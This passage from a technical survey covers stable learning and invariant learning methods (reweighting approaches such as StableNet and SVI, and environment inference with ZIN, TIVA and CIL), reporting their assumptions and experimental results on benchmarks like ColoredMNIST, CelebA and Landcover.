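Global balancing, the method of Kuang and colleagues, borrows from causal inference. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, a statistician may weight patients so that those who took it and those who did not have the same average age, weight and so on. Global balancing treats every binary covariate in turn as the drug and looks for one set of weights that balances the others in every case:

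$$\min_W\ \sum_j\Big\|\,\overline{X}_{-j}^{\,W}(X_j=1)-\overline{X}_{-j}^{\,W}(X_j=0)\Big\|^2.$$

Here $\overline{X}_{-j}^{\,W}(X_j=1)$ is the weighted average of the other covariates among examples with $X_j=1$. The algorithm learns the weights $W$ together with a logistic regression. A deep version first compresses the covariates with an autoencoder, then balances the resulting codes. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter code. The basic version would leave the example with $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ unchanged, because it compares the covariates one at a time. The deep version could in principle detect the three-way relation if its code captured the product.

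Kuang and colleagues tested the deep version on about 108,000 reactions by WeChat users to a handbag advertisement. They trained it on users in their twenties. The method predicted about as well as ordinary logistic regression for that age group and better for the three older groups. But its errors varied more across age groups than those of the baselines until the researchers resampled the data so that every group had the same share of likes.

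Decorrelated weighting extends the idea to continuous covariates. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, write the outcome as $Y=S\beta_S+g(S)+\varepsilon$, where $g$ is the part that a linear model omits. If $V$ is correlated with $g(S)$, least squares gives it a non-zero coefficient, as in the example above. Their main objective is

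$$\min_{W,\beta}\ \sum_i W_i\,(Y_i-X_i\beta)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}_W(X_j,X_k)^2<\lambda,$$

with further limits on the size of the weights and coefficients. Their proof that the bias disappears requires all the covariates to be mutually independent, but the constraint only makes pairs uncorrelated.

In their simulations, removing pairwise correlations was often enough. The omitted term was the product of three invariant features, and the spurious correlation came from a biased selection of examples similar to the one in HRM's simulation. With 2,000 examples and ten covariates, weighting reduced the error in $V$'s coefficients from 0.332 to 0.077. The average prediction error across test environments fell only from 0.514 to 0.473, but its standard deviation fell from 0.090 to 0.012. With 40 covariates and a somewhat weaker bias, weighting reduced the error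 in $V$'s coefficients only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.606.

As in the example, the weighted model did worse than least squares when the test data resembled the training data. The same happened when Kuang and colleagues predicted air pollution in ten US states from the weather. They trained on a single state, and weighting helped only in states whose weather differed substantially from the training state's. They chose the settings using data from four states, so the experiment still used some environment labels.

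A third approach targets the whole joint distribution. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, set each weight to the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_p)}{P(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_p)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination $x$ would be if the covariates were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. To estimate the ratio, the algorithm randomly resamples each column of the data separately, which creates a second dataset with independent columns, and then trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier gives an original example a 20% chance of coming from the resampled data, the example gets a weight proportional to $0.2/0.8$.

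If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ were independent, each combination of their values would have probability $1/8$. The actual probability is 0.2 if $V=S_1S_2$ and 0.05 otherwise, so the formula gives exactly the weights 0.625 and 2.5. But the classifier must be able to learn a three-way interaction, because a linear one would find no difference between the two datasets.

Shen and colleagues give another reason for weighting. When covariates are strongly correlated, a small error in the model's form can produce a large error in its coefficients. If the omitted term is never larger than $\delta$, the coefficients can be wrong by as much as $\delta/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For two standardized covariates with correlation 0.9, $\gamma^2$ is 0.1 and the bound is about $3.2\delta$, and at a correlation of 0.99 the bound is $10\delta$.

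In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and 1,000 examples, density-ratio weighting lowered the average prediction error from 1.476 to 1.225. With 500 examples, it made no difference to the prediction error and slightly worsened the coefficients. As the paper describes the simulation, however, the "omitted" term was a linear function of the covariates. A linear model can absorb such a term, so every weighting should give the same coefficients in a large sample. The theory therefore does not explain the gain.

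The test on King County house prices, a dataset also used to test HRM, is more informative. The weighted model did about as well as the others on houses from the training period and the following two decades, and much better on houses from the four periods after that.

### StableNet

Pixels are poor covariates because no single pixel represents a dog or the water behind it. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces StableNet, which weights images so that the features in a network's learned representation become independent.

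Zero correlation does not rule out a nonlinear relation between two features. StableNet therefore passes each feature through several random cosine functions, called random Fourier features:

$$h(z)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega z+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

If two features are independent, every such function of one is uncorrelated with every such function of the other. In practice, Zhang and colleagues consider five functions per feature enough to detect dependence. If $u(Z_i)$ and $v(Z_j)$ are the vectors of cosines for features $i$ and $j$, the weights minimize

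$$\sum_{i<j}\big\|\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(u(Z_i),\,v(Z_j)\big)\big\|_F^2,$$

the sum of all the squared covariances. Training alternates between updating the network on the weighted images and updating the weights. Because a network sees only a small batch of images at a time, StableNet also keeps a running summary of earlier features and weights, so that the new weights reflect more than the current batch.

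The table compares StableNet with the same type of network trained normally and with the best competing method in each test. Besides PACS, the tests used VLCS (four photo collections combined), NICO (objects in varied settings) and MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds). In the unbalanced tests, one source supplied five times as many training images as each of the others.

| Test | Ordinary network | Best competitor | StableNet |
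|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.9% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| NICO, unbalanced, settings differ by class | 51.7% | 57.6% | 59.8% |
| MNIST-M, random backgrounds | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| MNIST-M, one background for 95% of each class | 66.1% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| PACS, balanced | 79.9% | 85.2% | 84.7% |

On MNIST-M, the backgrounds that were most common in one class during training were most common in a different class at test. StableNet's advantage over the ordinary network grew from 0.4 points with random backgrounds to 9.4 points when background and class were most strongly correlated, as expected if the method removes reliance on the background. On NICO, a version that removed only linear correlations did worse than the full method.

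These results support the method better than its theory does. The penalty considers only pairs of features, so even with the cosines it would be zero from the start for $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$. Independent features also do not necessarily separate an object from its background, because a single learned feature can respond to both.

### Which variables survive the weighting

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, interpret stable learning as a way of selecting variables. They call a set $S$ of covariates stable if

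$$\mathbb E[Y\mid S]=\mathbb E[Y\mid X],$$

so that the remaining covariates would not improve the prediction of $Y$'s average value. The minimal stable variable set is a stable set from which nothing can be removed. If every combination of covariate values has positive probability, there is exactly one such set. When $Y$ is a function of some covariates plus independent noise, it consists of those covariates, which are the direct causes of $Y$.

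The minimal stable set can be smaller than the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant to the whole distribution of $Y$. For example, a variable that affects only the variance of $Y$ belongs to the Markov boundary but not to the minimal stable set, because it does not help predict the average of $Y$.

Xu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and weights that make the covariates independent with mean zero, weighted least squares gives a coefficient of zero to every variable outside the minimal stable set. This holds even if $Y$ depends nonlinearly on the covariates. With finite data, the squared error in the coefficients has one part that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and another that depends on the errors in the estimated weights. More data removes the second part only if it also improves the weights.

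For variables inside the set, their theorem guarantees only that, for each one, some suitable weighting gives it a non-zero coefficient. Even this fails in the example above. $S_2$ is in the minimal stable set because the value of $S_1S_2$ depends on it, but the only weighting that makes the three covariates independent with mean zero gives $S_2$ a coefficient of $\mathbb E[S_2Y]=0$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a relevant variable can be missed if it is uncorrelated with $Y$ after weighting, and call this very rare. Such cases occur when a variable matters only through an interaction, so a user who selects variables this way before training a flexible model on them could lose a useful one.

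In simulations with five invariant features and five others, decorrelated and density-ratio weighting ranked the invariant features higher than eight standard selection methods did. Decorrelated weighting failed when the outcome was a complex nonlinear function and the spurious correlation was strong, but density-ratio weighting still did well. The theory covers regression and two-class problems with weighted least squares, so it does not directly apply to StableNet, which trains a deep network on problems with many classes.

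### Why ColoredMNIST remains unsolved

In ColoredMNIST, the colour depends on the final label, so it carries information about the label that the shape does not. The table shows how often the label is 1 when the shape points to label 1 and the colour to label 0.

| Environment | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|
| First training environment | 43% |
| Second training environment | 25% |
| Both pooled | 35% |
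| Test | 96% |

The label's dependence on the full set of covariates changes, which violates an assumption of stable learning. In the pooled data, the minimal stable variable set contains both shape and colour, so a method that identified this set perfectly would keep colour.

Reweighting does not help here. To make shape and colour independent, the weights must give each of their four combinations the same total weight. Predicting from colour then becomes less accurate, falling from 85% to 80%, but predicting from shape falls further, from 75% to 65%. The model trained with these weights therefore still predicts from colour when shape and colour indicate different labels. It would do the same on MCOLOR, where predicting from colour is correct.

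The assumption would hold if the dataset were changed slightly, so that colour matched the provisional label (before the random flips) in 85% of images. Colour would then add no information about the final label once the shape was known. But it would predict that label only 67.5% of the time, compared with 75% for shape, so ERM would rely more on shape anyway. Under stable learning's assumption, a spurious feature can never predict better than the invariant features together. It may appear to if the model uses the invariant features badly or the sample is small.

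Kuang and colleagues tried global balancing on data that violate the assumption. They selected examples partly by whether the spurious features matched the label, which makes those features informative even when the invariant ones are known. Balancing still gave more stable predictions than ordinary logistic regression. They attribute this to the correlation between the label and the spurious features being weaker once the invariant features are taken into account. ColoredMNIST is less favourable to balancing because its invariant feature indicates the wrong label a quarter of the time, so colour can add a lot of information about the label.

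Waterbirds fits the assumption much better. The bird almost always determines the label, so the background adds little information for anyone who can recognize the bird. More generally, stable learning is plausible when the inputs contain nearly everything that determines the label, and implausible when the label is noisy and some inputs are effects of the label.

### Overlap and the cost in data

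Reweighting can make rare combinations of covariate values count for more, but it cannot create missing ones. Stable learning therefore also assumes overlap, meaning that every value of a covariate must be possible whatever values the others take. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, no set of weights could make bird type and background independent.

Kuang and colleagues call overlap a strong assumption. Exact balance between binary covariates requires every combination of values to appear in the data. Twenty covariates have more than a million combinations, but the largest simulated training set had 4,000 examples. Kuang and colleagues could therefore balance the covariates only approximately, and the autoencoder is partly meant to reduce the number of dimensions to balance.

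Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when all combinations of features are present. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds had just two features, one for the type of bird and one for the background. The density-ratio weights would be 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. The effective sample size would be about 1,190 of the 4,795 images, or 25%, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count 54 times as much as a waterbird on water.

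Continuous covariates can be worse. For two normally distributed covariates with correlation $\rho$, the mean squared density-ratio weight is

$$\mathbb E[w^2]=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}\qquad\text{for } |\rho|<0.5.$$

Suppose two jointly Gaussian covariates are reweighted to make them independent, with weights that average 1. If their correlation is 0.4, the mean squared weight is 1.4, which leaves an effective sample size of 71% of the original. At a correlation of 0.5 or above, the mean squared weight is infinite because a few examples in the tails would need enormous weights. Estimated weights stay finite in practice, but then they do not make covariates this strongly correlated fully independent.

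Shen and colleagues show that weighting reduces the error caused by misspecification but increases the error caused by noise, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb E[w^2]/n}$. This increase, known as variance inflation, fits the weaker results with 500 examples.

Much of the loss is avoidable, because correlations among the invariant features are harmless. For example, a house's floor area and number of bedrooms may both affect its price, and a model can use both even if they are correlated. Only the correlations between invariant and spurious features need to be removed, but the basic algorithms remove all correlations because they do not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

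Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, address this with a method called SVI, which alternates between weighting and selecting variables. The selection step learns a mask like HRM's, with a number $\mu_i$ that serves as the estimated probability that covariate $i$ is invariant. The weighting step then minimizes

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\big((1-\mu_i\mu_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i,X_j)\big)^2.$$

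If two covariates both have $\mu=0.9$, the factor is 0.19 and their correlation hardly matters. If one has $\mu=0.9$ and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91 and the weights must remove most of the correlation. The selection step also penalizes the number of variables it keeps, so a spurious covariate with a small remaining coefficient drops out.

Yu and colleagues prove that with such a sparsity penalty, the probability of selecting the right variables approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. The proof requires only that correlations between invariant and spurious features be weak, not that the features be fully independent. This guarantee doesn't cover cases like the example above, where $V$ is uncorrelated with $S_1$ and $S_2$ and still picks up the omitted term. There is also no proof that the alternation converges, and an early mistake could reinforce itself. If SVI wrongly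 gives a spurious covariate a high $\mu$, the next round of weighting will preserve its correlations with the invariant features. The nonlinear version, which uses density-ratio weights, does not alternate.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) still addresses the same loss of effective sample size, and proposes averaging sample weights to reduce the variance. According to the paper, SVI needs the outcome $Y$ to learn its weights, and its rounds are slow because they cannot run in parallel. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) applies weighting to a different problem, measuring how much each feature matters when features are correlated.

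## Which auxiliary variables can substitute for environment labels?

Stable learning cannot solve ColoredMNIST, because the pooled images and labels are not enough to distinguish it from MCOLOR. Recording one auxiliary variable, $Z$, can be enough, even if $Z$ does not mark the environments exactly. Photographs often come with a date and location, and medical images with the name of a hospital. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features. They also worked out which conditions $Z$ must satisfy and used them to build a method, ZIN.

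### How ZIN infers environments from side information

ZIN trains a function $\rho$ that takes the side information $z_i$ of an example and returns $K$ numbers that add up to 1. The number $\rho^{(k)}(z_i)$ is the example's share in environment $k$. Let $R(\omega,\Phi)$ be the average loss of a representation $\Phi$ with a shared classifier $\omega$, and let $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ be the same average with each example weighted by its share in environment $k$. Each environment also gets its own classifier $\omega_k$ on the same representation. The objective is

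$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

The bracket measures the gain from fitting a separate classifier to environment $k$. The gain is zero if the features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Training pushes $\rho$ towards splits that make the gain large, and the predictor towards features that keep it small.

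When all the classifiers fit as well as possible and each example belongs wholly to one environment, the penalty is a difference of two conditional entropies:

$$H(Y\mid\Phi(X))-H(Y\mid\Phi(X),\rho(Z)).$$

With logarithmic loss, $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach from the given information, so the penalty is how much knowing the environment lowers that loss.

Suppose the two training environments of ColoredMNIST were two successive years, and each image was tagged with its year. The best split by $Z$ would then be the split by year, with the following losses and penalties.

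| Features kept | Loss | Penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.354 | 0.0085 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0 |

Shape has the lowest total only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. The penalty on colour is small because colour's reliability changes only from 80% to 90%, so $\lambda$ has to be large.

### The two conditions

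ZIN's guarantee rests on two conditions on $Z$. First, $Z$ must add nothing about the label once the invariant features $X_v$ are known. For every function $\rho$,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v).$$

Second, every spurious feature must be unstable across some split by $Z$. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there must be a function $\rho$ with

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ \ge\ C>0.$$

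The proof that these conditions suffice applies when ZIN chooses among subsets of given features, and it compares the full set of invariant features with every other subset. By the first condition, the invariant features incur no penalty, so their total loss is at most $H(Y)$, the loss of a predictor that uses no features. A subset that contains a spurious feature incurs a penalty of at least $\delta C$, where the constant $\delta$ comes from an extra assumption that adding other features cannot make the penalty vanish. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore raises this subset's total loss above $H(Y)$. A subset that contains only some of the invariant features incurs no penalty, but it predicts worse, because Lin and colleagues also assume that each feature carries information the others lack. The full set of invariant features therefore has the lowest total loss. $\lambda$ also has an upper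 limit, because real classifiers only approximate the best fit and $\lambda$ multiplies the error.

Both conditions are also necessary, by similar arguments. If some split by $Z$ makes the invariant features look unstable, they incur a penalty, and for a large $\lambda$ another subset has a lower total of loss and penalty. If a spurious feature looks stable across every split, adding it to the invariant features lowers the loss without adding a penalty, so ZIN selects it. Because the first argument needs a large $\lambda$, a slight violation of the first condition may do little harm when $\lambda$ is moderate.

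ZIN's theorem evaluates each candidate subset on the split that is worst for that subset, but its implementation uses one split for all of them. The implementation replaces the penalty with squared gradients, as IRM does, and trains in two stages. It first learns $\rho$ while training the predictor by ERM, then freezes $\rho$ and trains for invariance. A spurious feature that ERM ignored in the first stage may therefore appear stable across the learned split.

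### Why the split may not depend on the label

EIIL gives each example its own assignment, which can depend on the label. Lin and colleagues prove that such free assignments violate the first condition. If the assignment encodes the label, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho)$ drops to zero even though $H(Y\mid X_v)$ does not.

The effect on ZIN's objective would be drastic. Since the shares of each example add up to 1, the objective equals

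$$(1+\lambda)\,R(\omega,\Phi)-\lambda\sum_k R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi).$$

If examples can be assigned to environments freely, they can be split by class. Each environment's own classifier can then reach zero loss on any representation, even a constant one, by always predicting that environment's class. The objective reduces to $(1+\lambda)$ times the ordinary loss, so minimizing it is ERM. EIIL avoids this because it searches for the split only once, against a frozen reference model.

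A simulation with a two-dimensional location as $Z$ supports the theory. The spurious feature's reliability changed only along the second coordinate. When $\rho$ received that coordinate or both, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was about 77%. When $\rho$ received only the first coordinate, which violates the second condition, accuracy was 16.8%, about the same as ERM. Accuracy was 26.0% when $\rho$ received the inputs and 58.9% when it received both inputs and labels.

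### Choosing the variable

The conditions are easiest to apply with a causal graph. Take a model that reads chest X-rays, in which the state of the lungs determines the diagnosis. Sicker patients are more often scanned lying down, and how often depends on the hospital:

$$\text{lungs}\rightarrow\text{diagnosis}\rightarrow\text{position}\leftarrow\text{hospital}.$$

The hospital is a suitable $Z$ here. The first condition holds because, given the state of the lungs, the diagnosis is independent of the hospital. The second holds because the link between position and diagnosis differs between hospitals. The hospital would still be suitable if one hospital also treated more lung disease. That would add an arrow from hospital to lungs, but the state of the lungs would still account for any association between hospital and diagnosis.

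Now suppose that each hospital applies its own diagnostic threshold:

$$\text{lungs}\rightarrow\text{diagnosis}\leftarrow\text{hospital}.$$

If two patients with the same lungs can get different diagnoses at different hospitals, the hospital carries information about the label that the lungs lack, and ZIN would penalize the lung feature it should keep. A variable caused by the label is unsuitable for the same reason. For example, a treatment given after the diagnosis reveals the diagnosis.

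The spurious feature itself is therefore often a poor choice of $Z$. In ColoredMNIST, for example, colour carries information about the label that shape does not, which violates the first condition.

Lin and colleagues advise using as many auxiliary variables as possible, provided that none is a direct cause or effect of the label and that the invariant features block every path between the variables and the label. Adding variables makes it more likely that each spurious feature varies with at least one of them. The invariant features are unknown at the start, so users have to rely on their knowledge of how the data arose to judge whether those features block every path.

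### Experiments with recorded side information

The main simulation uses time as $Z$. An invariant feature agrees with the label at a constant rate, while a spurious feature's rate of agreement changes once, halfway through the period. The four test environments each use a different rate for the spurious feature, from 99.9% down to 10%. The table gives the mean and worst accuracy over these environments for two of the six settings.

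| Method | Environment information | Large change: mean | Large change: worst | Small change: mean | Small change: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 75.4% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 7.6% |
| EIIL | None | 38.4% | 16.8% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| HRM | None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ZIN | Time | 87.5% | 85.4% | 73.6% | 64.7% |
| IRM | True environments | 87.6% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 65.3% |

In the first setting, the spurious feature's rate falls from 99.9% to 70% and the invariant feature is right 90% of the time. In the second, the spurious rate falls only to 90% and the invariant feature is right 80% of the time. ZIN stayed within a percentage point of IRM in all six settings, so having to find the boundary between the two periods barely reduced its accuracy. HRM stayed at chance level (50%) throughout and apparently learned nothing useful on this task.

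Inferred environments can work better than recorded ones. In a version with four regions, the regions formed two pairs, and both regions in a pair had the same spurious correlation. ZIN merged the duplicates and reached 77.3% in the worst test environment, while IRM with the four true regions reached 70.0%. The cats-and-dogs example behind HRM also suggests that the correct partition is not always the most useful one.

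Experiments on real data test the choice of $Z$ as well as the algorithm. To predict house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built up to 1950, tested on later ones, and used the year of construction as $Z$. The year affects prices directly, which would violate the first condition, but they normalized prices among houses built in the same year. This removes the year's effect on the average price, though the value of an extra bathroom might still change over time. ZIN's mean squared error on the later houses was 0.334, compared with 0.476 for ERM and 0.446 for IRM with decades as environments.

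The CelebA task was to recognize smiling, and the researchers selected the data so that smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN did not receive the gender labels, but it could use up to seven other annotated attributes, such as "Young", "Eyeglasses" and "Big Nose".

| Method | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, one attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
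| ZIN, seven attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM with gender labels | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using one attribute gave no improvement over ERM, while using seven closed most of the gap to IRM. This fits the advice to use many variables, because several weak correlates of gender together identify it better than one does. However, the list is open to criticism because it includes "High Cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so this annotation may well be an effect of the label.

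The Landcover task is to classify vegetation and land use from satellite time series. Models were trained on locations outside Africa and tested in Africa. ERM scored 58.3%, which fell to 54.8% when it received climate variables as extra inputs. ZIN scored 62.5% with climate as $Z$ and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the first condition, since climate helps determine what grows in a place. But location largely determines climate and can carry some of the same information, so the two probably differ in how far they violate the condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without side information, so the gain from knowing the location was small.

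### Searching the inputs for a suitable variable

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, tried to remove the need for a user to choose $Z$. Their method, TIVA, looks among the inputs for variables that are independent of the label and infers environments from those. It adds a constraint to ZIN's objective,

$$I(u(X),Y)=0,$$

where $u(X)$ is the part of the input that the environment function receives and $I$ is mutual information. Independence of the label is something an algorithm can estimate from pooled data, whereas ZIN's first condition involves the unknown invariant features.

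The proof that independence is enough uses two standard assumptions from causal inference. The Markov property says that a variable is independent of everything that is not its direct or indirect effect, once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness says that the data contain no independences except those that the causal graph implies. The argument takes three steps:

1. $u(X)$ is independent of the label. By faithfulness, it cannot be an effect of the label, because effects depend on their causes.
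2. Since $u(X)$ is not an effect of the label, the Markov property makes it independent of the label given the label's direct causes.
3. The direct causes are the invariant features $X_v$, so $u(X)$ satisfies ZIN's first condition.

The inputs must still include some variable that is independent of the label and across which every spurious feature is unstable. Random noise is independent of the label, but spurious features are stable across it. When Tan and colleagues replaced time with noise in the simulation, TIVA did about as well as ERM.

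TIVA has two versions. TIVA-s, for tabular data, learns which columns help predict the label and passes the others to the environment function. Those other columns may still depend on the label, since a column can be informative on its own but redundant given better ones. TIVA-f, for images and other complex inputs, trains an encoder to keep information about the input while making it hard for a second network to predict the label from the encoding.

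In the simulation with time among the inputs, TIVA-s scored 79.6% in the worst test environment when the spurious correlation changed strongly, not far behind ZIN. When the correlation changed only a little, TIVA-s fell to 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN. On CelebA, where both versions of TIVA received only the images, TIVA-f had a worst accuracy of 60.3%, well above ERM, but TIVA-s had 45.7%, slightly below ERM. The environments inferred on CelebA did differ in the right way, with smiling matching gender in 65% of one and 37% of the other. On house prices and Landcover, both versions did slightly better than ZIN.

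### Where faithfulness can fail

Tan and colleagues note that TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem, and ColoredMNIST with a recorded year shows why. In the rival explanation, colour causes the label and the label affects the shape. Colour's agreement with the label rises from 80% to 90% between the two years, so under this explanation the year must influence how the label depends on colour. But half of the labels are 1 in both years, so year and label are independent. The rival explanation can still reproduce the data perfectly, but only if the year influences the label without changing the label's frequency, which the faithfulness assumption rules out.

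Such hidden influences are plausible. Suppose annotators mislabelled 10% of the digits in one year and 30% in the next, with equal numbers of both classes in each year. The year would again be independent of the label, so it would pass TIVA's test. But shape would predict the label correctly 90% of the time in one year and 70% in the other, so the invariance penalty would fall on shape. Similarly, if a dataset maker balances the classes within each hospital, the hospital becomes independent of the label, and TIVA's test would not detect any difference in diagnostic standards between hospitals.

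A further problem is that a learned function of the inputs can be independent of the label and still split the data badly. One such function is whether an image's shape and colour point to the same label. In the ColoredMNIST pool they do so in 67.5% of images with label 0 and 67.5% of images with label 1, so this agreement is independent of the label. Shape is right in 94% of the images where the two features agree and 35% of those where they disagree, while colour is right in 94% and 65%. Splitting the data this way therefore makes shape look less stable than colour. TIVA's theorem covers only the selection of whole columns. This failure cannot occur there, because neither shape nor colour is independent of the label, so TIVA would fall back on ERM. TIVA-f searches a much larger class of functions and has no such protection.

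### A rerun with the same side information

A different group reran these methods in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025). The paper builds on *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024), which showed that ZIN and TIVA can be written as one min-max problem. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain, and here it measures how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the classifier. Wang, Lai and Zhong gave EIIL, ZIN and TIVA the same seven attributes on CelebA and the same locations on Landcover. The table shows their results for the worst test environment beside the original ones, using the better version of TIVA.

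| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, rerun | Landcover, original | Landcover, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.5% | 72.4% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| ZIN | 67.3% | 60.3% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| TIVA | 60.3% | 72.8% | 68.3% | 53.5% |
| IRM | 75.0% | 74.1% | not tested | 64.3% |

The rankings changed on both datasets. ZIN went from the best of the three on CelebA to the worst, and TIVA went from best to worst on Landcover. Some of this may be because the original EIIL and TIVA runs on CelebA did not use the attributes. But ZIN had the same seven attributes both times and still lost seven points. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence about which of these methods is better. The rerun of the time simulation is harder to use because its setup must have differed from the original. IRM's worst accuracy in the rerun was 85.6%, but in the original setting with the same parameters, no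 predictor can exceed 80% in every test environment.

Wang and colleagues also propose learning the penalty weight $\lambda$ with a small network that takes the feature extractor's parameters as input and is trained to maximize the penalty. Adding this to ZIN raised worst accuracy from 60.3% to 69.0% on CelebA and from 64.7% to 64.9% on Landcover, and cut mean error on house prices from 0.320 to 0.274. Learning the weight could plausibly remedy ZIN's sensitivity to $\lambda$, but it does not relax either condition on $Z$.

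### Time as a continuous variable

ZIN learns how to divide time into a few periods. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows why an ordinary invariance penalty fails if we instead treat every day or minute as its own environment. The paper analyses risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes the variance of the average loss across environments. An invariant feature should have the same average loss in every environment and so receive no penalty.

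With few examples per environment, chance variation in the average loss outweighs the real differences between environments. Suppose $n$ examples are divided evenly among $T$ environments, and the loss on one example has variance $\sigma^2$ around its environment's mean. The measured average in each environment has a random error with variance $\sigma^2T/n$. Summed over all environments, these errors add $\sigma^2T^2/n$ to the penalty, while the real differences add an amount that grows only in proportion to $T$. If the loss is noisier for the invariant feature than for the spurious one, REx can select the spurious feature.

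Lin, Zhou and colleagues say the method risks failing once a dataset of $n$ examples is split into about $\sqrt n$ environments. Their variance calculation suggests a looser limit, set by a fixed number of examples per environment. If the standard deviation is 1 for individual losses and 0.1 for the environments' true average losses, noise and signal are equal at 100 examples per environment, whatever the size of the dataset. With one example per environment, the method fails by either threshold.

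IRM and REx can fail when environments are split too finely. One experiment divided the two environments of ColoredMNIST, which together hold 50,000 training images, into more and more pieces. At 1,024 pieces of about 49 images each, test accuracy was 50.4% for IRM and 51.7% for REx, where guessing gives 50%. The images were the same throughout, but the algorithms no longer had the information that neighbouring pieces belonged together.

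Merging neighbouring times into larger blocks is the obvious repair, but a user has to know where the spurious relation changes. Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL) avoids blocks by reversing the test. Invariance requires label and time to be independent given the features. Instead of asking whether time helps to predict the label, CIL asks whether the label helps to predict time. It trains one function $h$ to predict the time $t$ from the features alone and another, $g$, to predict it from the features and the label:

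$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell(w(\Phi(x)),y)+\lambda\Big((h(\Phi(x))-t)^2-(g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2\Big)\Big].$$

If the features are invariant, the label does not improve prediction, so the two errors are equal. Both functions are trained on the whole dataset, so the number of distinct times does not matter.

In ColoredMNIST, let $t$ be 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Red images with label 1 have an average $t$ of 1.53, since colour and label agree more often in the second environment. Red images with label 0 have an average of 1.33, so the label helps to predict $t$ even when colour is known. For images whose shape points to label 1, the average is 1.5 with either label.

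The paper proves that the penalty is zero exactly when, given the features, also knowing the label doesn't change the average time, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in the first and last thirds of the period and in 60% in the middle third. The average time would be the midpoint for every combination of colour and label, so CIL would accept colour as invariant. Predicting the square of the time as well would reveal that colour's relationship with the label changes.

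CIL reached 67.2% accuracy on the version of ColoredMNIST with 1,024 environments, where the best of nine other methods reached 58.3%. On a harder version, in which the colour's reliability drifted steadily over 1,000 time points, CIL scored 57.2%, which was better than the alternatives but far below the 75% that shape alone would give.

In the tests on real data, the auxiliary variable was the year of construction for predicting house prices, the customer's age for insurance fraud, and the minute of the day for server load at Alipay, a payment company.

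| Task | ERM | Best competing method | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, later houses | 73.9% | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| Insurance fraud, older customers | 72.8% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Server load, 10:00 to 15:00 | 57.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |

The server data had 1,440 minutes with 30 records each, which is close to the case where ordinary penalties fail. CIL made a gain there, but it was less accurate than ERM on times like those in the training data (81.3% versus 90.0%).

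CIL needs no partition, but it still needs a suitable auxiliary variable. If time affects the label directly, an invariant feature will fail CIL's test, as it fails ZIN's. This could be a problem in the insurance case, because age might influence fraud in ways that the 13 recorded features don't capture.

### Metadata in recent work

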